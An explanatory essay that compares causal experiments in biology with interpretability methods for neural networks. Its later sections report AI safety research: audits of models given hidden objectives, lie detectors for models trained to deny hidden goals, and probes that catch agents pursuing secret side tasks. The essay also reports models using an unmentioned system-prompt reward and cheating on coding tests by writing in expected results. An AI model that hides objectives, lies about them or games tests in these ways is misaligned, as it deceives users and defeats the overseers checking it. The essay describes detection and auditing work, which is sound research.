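Researchers can test whether a model uses information it doesn't mention by changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting difference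 in activations. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect, so the model had used the information about the reward. However, the behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

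## What interventions reveal when every part can be changed

When researchers steered Opus 4.6 away from even numbers, they changed one thing inside the model and observed the effect on its answers. Biologists also need experiments to tell causes from correlations, but even in a dish they can't observe the same cell both with and without a gene.

### From association to cause in biology

In a *knockout* experiment, biologists disable a gene in some animals or cells and compare them with others that still have it. The main assumption is that nothing else differs between the two groups. But a mouse that has lacked a gene since conception has also developed without it, and related genes may have taken over some of its function.

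A *pooled CRISPR screen* runs thousands of such experiments in one dish. CRISPR uses a short piece of RNA, the guide, to lead a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA. Biologists put guides for many genes into viruses and infect a large population of cells, using few enough viruses that most infected cells get only one guide. Single-cell RNA sequencing then measures each cell's RNA counts and identifies its guide. To estimate what a gene does, biologists take the average RNA counts of cells with a guide for that gene and subtract the average counts of cells with a harmless guide. They assume that chance alone decided which cell got which guide, and that each guide disables its target and nothing else. If a guide often fails, the estimated effect is too small. For example, if losing a gene lowers another gene's RNA by 10 units, but only 70% of the cells with the guide lose the gene,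 the measured drop is 7.

For people, biologists can use *Mendelian randomisation*, which treats inherited variants as natural experiments. Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is a matter of chance, much like the assignment of patients in a drug trial. If a variant raises the level of a protein, then

effect of the protein on the disease = effect of the variant on the disease / effect of the variant on the protein

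If the variant raises the protein by 2 units and the risk of a disease by 1 percentage point, the protein's estimated effect is half a point per unit. The main assumption is that the variant affects the disease only through this protein. If 0.6 of that point came from the variant's effect on a neighbouring gene, the protein's true effect would be 0.2 points per unit. Researchers have used this method to correct some plausible beliefs. For example, people with more C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, have more heart disease, but variants that raise the protein don't raise the risk, so it probably isn't a cause.

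### The same input, run twice

A researcher can run a prompt through a neural network, change a single activation, and run the same prompt again. If the numerical set-up is the same, any difference in the output comes from the change, so the researcher does not need a control group or an average over thousands of cells.

Interventions on a network differ in how many inputs they affect. Activation patching affects one run, often at a single token, and has no close counterpart in genetics. Editing a weight changes how the network processes every later input, as a gene knockout affects everything a cell does afterwards. Ablation can be applied to one run or to every input, and setting a neuron to zero on every input has the same effect as setting all of its outgoing weights to zero.

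An edit that can be repeated exactly may still not do what its makers intended. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by retraining its weights, then check that its score on a test of that knowledge has dropped. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been retrained this way to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The test score drops in either case, so Shone and Dunlap had to look at individual neurons to tell the two apart.

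### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose one network outputs max(A, B), the larger of two parts' values, and another outputs min(A, B), the smaller. In both, A and B are 1.

| Parts left in place | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, removing either part changes nothing, so someone who ablated one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second, removing either part eliminates the output, so each seems to be responsible for all of it. The effects of the single ablations add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although the output is 1 in both.

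Geneticists have long known the first pattern as *synthetic lethality*, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but not of both. Tumours with a broken BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have lost one way of repairing DNA and depend more on the others. Drugs that block the PARP enzymes, which help repair DNA, kill many of these tumour cells but spare most healthy ones.

One common remedy is to average each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. In the max network, the first removal has an effect of 0 and the second has an effect of 1, so each part gets an average of 0.5. The shares now add up to 1, but the min network gives the same shares, because there the first removal has an effect of 1 and the second has an effect of 0. Only the full table, not the averages, shows whether a part is spare or indispensable.

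A full table for *n* parts has 2ⁿ rows, which is about a million for 20 parts and about 10³⁰ for 100. Testing only pairs takes far less work. The 9,972 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in use in their small language model form about 50 million pairs, and at 1,000 tests a second, testing them all on a single prompt would take 14 hours. But if the output were max(A, B, C), with all three equal to 1, ablating any two would leave it unchanged, so pair tests would miss the parts' joint effect. Adversarial ablation searches for damaging combinations without trying them all, but it can't prove that none remain.

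So other kinds of evidence are still useful even when we can change every part. Someone who could read max(A, B) directly from the weights would not need these experiments, and even a rough reading of the weights could show which parts to remove together.

### States a network never reaches

Zeroing an activation sounds like removing its information, but zero is just another value, and it may be far from any that the neuron normally takes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on one scale. They use pairs of statements that are nearly identical, except that one is true and the other false. For a neuron that separates the two, they define the *dose* of setting it to a value v as

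λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 7 on the true statement and 5 on the false one.

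| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Its value on the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −6 | +6 |

Zeroing this neuron reverses the signal on the true statement and makes it six times as strong on the false one. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of statement might see the two effects cancel and conclude that the neuron has little effect.

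Values that are normal individually can also be abnormal together. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, are always equal in ordinary use, and a later neuron computes max(0, h₁ − h₂), so it is always 0. If a researcher patches h₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves h₂ at 0, the later neuron becomes 1. If anything downstream depends on its output, the patch may change the answer through a path that the network never ordinarily uses, and the researcher will credit h₁ with an effect it doesn't normally have.

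*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations outside a network's natural range, which is sometimes harmless and sometimes not. Researchers dispute how often this leads to wrong conclusions. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a chosen direction in activation space can succeed through a dormant parallel path, while Wu and colleagues questioned how common that is in practice. The same paper cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. It also contributes a set of cases where the right verdict is known, so that researchers can score methods for detecting harmful interventions.

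Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing an activation with its value on another real input instead of with zero. This helps less when parts are redundant, because researchers have to remove several parts at once to expose a spare one, and the more parts they change, the less the network's state resembles anything that occurs in use.

### Parts that seem to compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so would have given a network a reason to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after single attention heads were ablated, across the whole range of text used in training. The compensation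 was partial and noisy, and varied from head to head.

Cells compensate too, for example by making more RNA from a gene related to the missing one. A network can't adjust in that way because its weights are fixed. Anything it does after an ablation must follow from the weights it already had. It remained unclear whether some parts stay idle until a signal disappears or respond to that signal all the time.

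Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second. Suppose a core neuron adds 1 to the output, and a later neuron reads the core and always adds −0.4 times the core's signal, so the output is 0.6. Ablating the core removes both contributions, so the output falls by 0.6, although the core's direct contribution was 1. The later neuron was offsetting part of the core's effect all along, but because its contribution goes from −0.4 to 0 after the ablation, it appears to repair part of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a *counterweight*.

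A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, but partly reducing the core's signal can. At half the core's signal, the counterweight in the example contributes −0.2. A backup's contribution wouldn't change until the signal fell below some threshold.

The researchers tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then used the weights to find other neurons and directions that push the output towards or away from words such as "true" and "false". They changed the level of the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of these other components contributed to the verdict. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 made contributions that changed reliably and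 linearly with the core's signal. Fifty-two of these opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from opposing the verdict (−2.1) to supporting it (+3.9) as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. An ordinary ablation study might have recorded this change as a rescue.

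The response is linear only within the natural range of the core's activations, and it levels off beyond a full reversal. The large share of counterweights also reflects how the researchers chose their candidates, so we can't infer much from it about neurons in general. But on a different task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

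The weights also partly predicted which parts would respond. The better the core's output direction matched the weights with which a later part reads, the stronger the response tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. These correlations are weaker support than they look, because the match was related about as strongly to how much the part contributed before any intervention. Still, the study used all three kinds of evidence. It chose candidates from the weights, tested them by changing activations, and judged them by the outcome.

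### A chip with every transistor in view

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether full access to a simple computer chip is enough to understand it. The chip was the processor of an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, producing a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience.

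They also disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and a few of these transistors seemed to be dedicated to a single game. The results can be compared with how the chip actually works.

| Method | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types | There is one physical type |
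| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some are needed for only one game | Transistors perform simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors follow it closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Using past activity in one region to predict another | In Pitfall, the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | It does |
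| Reducing all activity to six hidden variables | Some match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

The last method, a relative of MOFA, recovered true variables. But someone who knew only those variables would not know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a circuit that adds them.

The study is an incomplete test of multi-omics integration because Jonas and Kording applied each method separately and never combined the wiring, the recordings and the effects of damage in one analysis. They also studied the chip only while it started up games, because the simulation was too slow to play them for long and had no working controls. They say that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A researcher studying a language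 model can design inputs that repeatedly call for a single operation.

Engineers understand this chip, and they didn't need better access to it than Jonas and Kording had. They had the right concepts, such as registers, adders and instructions, and knew what to look for. The study is therefore good evidence that standard statistics can fail to explain a system even when the data are complete, but it doesn't show that the chip can't be explained.

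### What the worm's wiring diagram predicts

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published most of its wiring diagram in 1986. A later paper, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, describes such a diagram as probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

The diagram has helped biologists work out particular circuits, such as those that turn a sensation into a movement. It was hard to judge how well it predicted the whole system until Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those possible. By a strict statistical test,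 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, had a reliable connection.

Neurons with a direct physical connection were more likely to respond to each other than those several steps apart, and pairs tended to respond more when a simulation based on the wiring diagram predicted a strong response. But many directly wired pairs showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. Across all pairs, the simulation's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

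One reason is that the diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs in their simulation to their measurements, agreement improved but was still poor. Another reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that can reach other neurons without a direct connection. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

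The measurements also have limits. The worms were immobilised and genetically altered, and were less active than normal worms. Responses varied from trial to trial, sometimes even in sign.

Biologists have since tried to supply what the diagram lacks. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines gene activity, anatomy and tests of which neuropeptides bind to which receptors to produce a draft map of the wireless signals. This is integration in the multi-omics sense, and it was worthwhile because no single source could have produced the map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the neurons that control crawling and activates them one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did in real worms. Without input, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forward.

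The map of the worm's nervous system was incomplete in ways that matter, so it isn't proof that a complete map fails to explain a nervous system, though it is often cited as such. Having that map is like knowing which neurons in a neural network connect to which, without knowing the weights. In many networks, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so a list of connections alone would be nearly useless. A network also has none of the worm's wireless signals. The computer chip is a closer comparison because, as in a network, nothing was hidden.

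### Access or methods?

The usual reply to both cases is that particular methods failed and better ones may succeed. Cell biologists have a similar debate about whole-cell simulations. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell-division cycle in frog embryos, both of which reproduce its timing. The detailed model has 13 adjustable numbers and can match the timing with about 85% of the production and breakdown rates the researchers tried, so a match reveals almost nothing about those rates. The simpler model has 3 adjustable numbers, builds in a measured switch-like response, and matches the timing with only about 2% of the rates tried.

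A trained network doesn't have this problem, since researchers know all of its weights exactly. But Gelens and colleagues distinguish determining a model's parameters from understanding how they produce its behaviour, and the first is possible without the second. Running a network predicts its behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain how the weights produce it. Gelens and colleagues stress that nobody has yet done the analysis that could make whole-cell models understandable, but that nothing in principle rules it out.

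For neural networks, the boldest form of the reply is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. The essay reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a well-known neuron that responded to both cats and cars and, on Cammarata's account, was detecting a V shape that they share.

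That report also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Shone and Dunlap's results give the essay limited support, since they show that single neurons are useful, and the claim that the whole network is readable is much stronger. In their results, single neurons in language models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

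The teams with the best access have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by splitting the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools for this in monitoring, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

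Difficulty was only part of the reason. Lindsey also points to recent misbehaviour that needs investigating, and to models that solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes their text a poorer guide to what they are doing. A team might set aside a promising long-term project for reasons like these. Even so, Anthropic's researchers could read and change every number in their models for years without reaching a complete explanation. This is strong evidence against the idea that access is enough, but weaker evidence against Cammarata, who thinks the field spent much of that time using the wrong tools.

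## Whether more kinds of evidence give better answers

Combining several kinds of evidence about a network might give more accurate answers than the best single kind, even if a complete explanation is out of reach. Biologists have repeatedly tested whether combining their data improves accuracy in this way, often by predicting how long cancer patients will live, and the results are mostly disappointing.

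### Predicting survival from tumours

*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on 18 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour measurements. Each dataset covered one kind of cancer, with 35 to 735 patients. It included four types of molecular data: mutations, gene copy numbers, RNA, and microRNA (short RNAs that regulate genes), along with 5 to 11 clinical variables, such as age and tumour stage. The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to four fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest. Their main score, the C-index, is roughly the share of patient pairs for which a model correctly predicts who dies first, so guessing scores 0.5.

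| Model | Data | Average C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Block forest (decision trees that keep the data types apart) | Clinical and molecular | 0.620 |
| Cox regression (a standard survival model) | Clinical only | 0.618 |
| Boosting, with priority for clinical variables | Clinical and molecular | 0.618 |
| Boosting, with all variables treated alike | Clinical and molecular | 0.552 |
| Lasso regression, with all variables treated alike | Clinical and molecular | 0.546 |

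Adding more than 90,000 molecular variables to a handful of clinical ones improved the best average score by only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.86). Even this gain may be overstated, because block forest, the method that achieved it, was originally chosen as the best of five variants on 20 datasets that included these 18.

The two boosting models had the same data, but one scored 0.618 and the other 0.552. When boosting treated all variables alike, it typically selected no clinical variables, because the molecular ones far outnumbered them. The method of combining data can therefore matter more than the amount of data.

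Molecular data did improve predictions for some cancers, though the averages don't show it. Among 419 patients with low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, the best model with molecular data scored 0.749, compared with 0.652 for the clinical model. Two other large gains came from datasets with only 14 and 17 deaths. With so few deaths, picking the best of a dozen models after seeing the scores can easily exaggerate the benefit. For four of the 18 cancers, no model beat the clinical one on this score.

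A later benchmark tested which types of molecular data improve predictions. It used 14 datasets from the same collection, added DNA methylation, and tried all 31 combinations of the five molecular types with five prediction methods, always including the clinical variables. The best results usually came from one to three types, and adding more tended to make the predictions worse. RNA alone or with microRNA was enough for most cancers, though methylation helped with some. Combinations of many types did no better on the larger datasets, which suggests that a shortage of patients doesn't explain the result.

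The benchmark paper emphasizes that prediction and explanation are different aims, and it expresses no doubt that several data types help with explanation. This is plausible. If an extra copy of a gene harms patients only by raising its RNA, then the copy number adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the RNA, but it explains why the RNA is high. However, the benchmark did not test whether more data types lead to better explanations, which would be much harder to score than predictions.

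### Why an extra data type can do harm

In theory, free evidence should never make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, because the reasoner can ignore whatever is useless. A statistical model has to learn what to ignore from a limited number of patients. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity have independent errors, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their simple average has an error of

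√(1² + 3²)/2 = 1.58

which is worse than using the first measurement alone. Giving the first a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1 reduces the error to 0.95. The second measurement therefore helps a little if we know how unreliable it is, and does harm if we don't.

*Evaluation and comparison of multi-omics data integration methods for cancer subtyping* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a different task. The researchers used ten methods to sort patients with nine cancers into subtypes without subtype labels, using all 11 combinations of two or more of four data types. They judged the groups by how clearly they separated, whether patients in different groups survived for different lengths of time, and, for some datasets, whether the groups matched established labels. For breast cancer, six combinations did better than average with at least five methods, but the combination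 of all four types was not among them. RNA with methylation met this standard for seven of the eight cancers in this part of the analysis.

Duan and colleagues suggest three reasons why more data can make results worse: noise in different data types may cancel out useful information, the types may repeat each other, and the methods may handle so much data poorly. They still found that, with the same number of subtypes, integration separated patients by survival better than single data types did in more than 60% of comparisons on average. But they analysed the single types with three ordinary clustering methods and the combinations with specialised ones, so some of the advantage may come from better methods instead of additional data.

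Choosing an integration method is also difficult. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Multitask benchmarking of single-cell multimodal omics integration methods*, compared 40 methods across seven tasks, using 64 real and 22 simulated datasets. A journal had reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected the results, which makes it harder to choose favourable comparisons afterwards. No method was best throughout. Several that separated cell types clearly were only moderately good at removing batch effects, and some that removed batch effects well blurred the cell types. A successor to MOFA selected marker genes more reproducibly than the two methods compared with it, but their markers were generally better at distinguishing cell types. Some methods also did well on simulated data and poorly on real data. The same could happen in interpretability, where researchers often test their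 tools on artificial problems with known answers.

### When two positive results are better than one

Suppose 10% of a certain group of language models have a hidden objective. A test is positive for 80% of the models that have one and 20% of those that don't. A positive result is therefore four times as likely if the model has a hidden objective, which statisticians express as a *likelihood ratio* of 4. Bayes' rule says

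odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If a second test with the same accuracy is also positive, the new probability depends on how the two tests are related. We can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the tests are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other.

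| Second test | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability after two positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent of the first | 16 | 64% |
| Copies the first half of the time, otherwise independent | 6 | 40% |
| Always copies the first | 4 | 31% |

A researcher who assumes independence when the second test merely repeats the first will report 64% instead of 31%. Independence depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. They may usually agree even if they are independent, because two good tests should agree whenever both are right.

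Tools that read the same activations can share mistakes even if they work differently. Suppose a pattern in the activations is present in 80% of models with a hidden objective but also in 20% of the others, perhaps because it also appears when a model merely discusses hidden objectives. Three tools look for it: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a *probe*, which is a classifier trained on activations. Each tool is 90% accurate at detecting whether the pattern is present, and their detection errors are independent. One positive report raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 24%, two raise it to 30%, and three to 31%. More tools of this kind can't raise it above 31%, because they can only establish that the pattern is there. Adding a positive result from a behavioural test with a likelihood ratio of 4 and errors unrelated to theirs would raise it to 64%.

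Probes do make this kind of mistake. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), probes that separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly also responded partly to scenarios that were only about deception. If the topic of deception shows up strongly in the activations, a sparse autoencoder would probably pick it up too.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on systems that block attempts to get dangerous information from a model, gives a direct example where combining different kinds of evidence helped. An activation probe combined with a separate classifier that reads the text stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers of different sizes brought only a modest improvement.

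### The philosophical case for independent methods

In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result *robust* if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it agree. He argued that methods that rest on different assumptions are unlikely to fail in the same way. A common example is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on atoms in the early twentieth century. Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas, obtained from phenomena as different as the jittering of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates were close, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist.

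The main objection is that scientists often can't tell whether their methods are independent. From the 1950s, microscopists saw folded membranes inside bacteria and named them mesosomes. Different laboratories saw them in different species, but most had preserved the cells with chemicals, and the chemicals produced the folds. Rapidly frozen cells had few or none. Because most of the laboratories shared this source of error, their many sightings provided little more evidence than one would have.

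For a neural network, prompts can have the same role as the chemicals. If researchers collect activations and outputs on the same prompts, and none of those prompts triggers a backdoor, neither kind of evidence will reveal it. Testing the outputs on different prompts, or examining the weights, would add more than taking a second kind of measurement from the same runs.

Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, has pointed out that different methods often disagree, and that Wimsatt's argument includes no guidance for those cases. In the example with two independent tests, one positive and one negative result would cancel out (4 × 1/4 = 1) and leave the probability at 10%. But that calculation requires knowing how accurate both tests are, and nobody knows this for most interpretability tools.

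### Five explanations of one prediction

Interpretation methods can give very different results for networks trained on DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three of these networks to predict whether a particular transcription factor binds to a given stretch of DNA. They then applied five methods that score each position's importance to a prediction. One method changes each letter and records the effect. Another gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up the network's sensitivity to each position along the way.

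The methods' scores often had little in common. The best-matched pair had an average rank correlation of only 0.37 across models and proteins, and one pair averaged −0.02. Agreement was better on the 20 positions that each method ranked highest. The best pair had an overlap of 0.49, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with that overlap share about 13 positions, although Zhou, Huang and Li describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

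The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. For the max(A, B) network, removing one part at a time also gave a different result from averaging over every order of removal, and both results were correct. But a reader may mistake either result for the single measure of A's importance.

Databases of known binding sites provided a check independent of the models. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern, the regions that the methods picked out typically overlapped the true site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero with all five methods. SP1 tends to bind where the letters G and C are common, and TBP where A and T are, so the models may have relied on the overall mix of letters instead of the site. If so, a method that pointed to the true site would have misidentified what the model used. Masking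 the positions that the methods ranked highest also barely changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP, which fits that explanation but could also mean that all five methods missed the parts of the sequence that mattered.

Few researchers would notice such problems in their own work. Zhou, Huang and Li had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and checked 100 of them by hand. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the interpretations, and under 3% reported validating them with laboratory experiments. Using several methods would at least show researchers that the answer depends on the method, though not which answer to trust.

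### Audits of models with something to hide

An audit is a more practical test, because researchers can plant a secret in a model and see who finds it. In 2025, four teams competed to find the hidden objective of an altered Claude model, the same one on which auditors later tried a natural language autoencoder. The teams did not know how the model had been trained. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

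Only one team lacked the extra access, and it had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell which of the two mattered, even though the result seems to favor combined evidence. It may have been the data, since the natural language autoencoder added nothing in the later audits once the auditors could search the text containing the secret. The same people also can't repeat the contest once they know the answer.

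AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

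| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of many raw texts, started by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Many answers with openings chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers while steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

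The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Some of these tools had looked useful when the researchers tested them without the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it. Agents often don't use a tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation came without a helper model, they never called it. Tools can also mislead agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents used their limited effort investigating those faults. Agents can also have the right evidence and not see what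 it means. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A better agent might avoid these failures to use evidence well. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The planted behaviours were also narrow additions to a finished model, which may make them easier to find in the activations than problems that develop throughout training. But the benchmark may also favour text tools, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues a text. With text continuation and a helper model, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but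 the same setup helped much less on models trained on conversations.

In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped but was not necessary. The model being studied had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, but two of the text tools raised the number to 15.

### What activations add to text

If the text already gives the answer away, activations have nothing to add. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) turns this into a condition that a useful detector has to meet:

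I(activations; outcome | surface of the text) > 0

Here, I is the information about the outcome that the activations add to the surface of the text, meaning its words, tone and length. Comparing the detector with the best simple rule based on the surface tests the condition. Length alone scored 0.566 in these tests, where guessing would score 0.5, so a detector that beats guessing may have learned little.

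Using the complete input instead of its surface would make this quantity zero for any single network. The network's activations could then only make the answer easier to find. However, two networks with different weights can have different activations even when the text is identical.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested both situations. They trained probes on the activations of large open models using 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. In the first situation, AI agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they were also told to pursue a secret side task. The best probe distinguished harmful steps from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was wider when the alarm threshold was set to give 1% false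 alarms, where the best probe on one large model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did.

The text monitors did not have access to the agents' written reasoning, and Hollinsworth and colleagues could not fairly test the strongest commercial models as monitors because these blocked too many requests. The result therefore doesn't show that activations beat text in general. The probes' main advantage may be that they need far less computation than a second large model. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for long tasks. If errors were independent, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in 63% of tasks with 100 steps.

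In the second situation, the text was uninformative by design. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in the same way, but one had been trained to pursue it. The denials alone therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and all the evidence came from the activations. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of a model's answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that read the tested model's reasoning. The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the first three detectors typically scored 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models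 trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, those three scored 0.50 to 0.65. The language model still scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the 13 models because their reasoning revealed what they believed, so this detector was not independent of the standard used to judge it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these models and one of their own. On five of the eight, their probes had AUROCs between 90% and nearly 100%. Better probes and more varied training data probably explain much of the improvement, though the studies used different scores, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies visible in the models' reasoning. A much simpler method did equally well. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which often revealed lies that the models' words concealed. Its median AUROC over the eight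 models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most complex probe.

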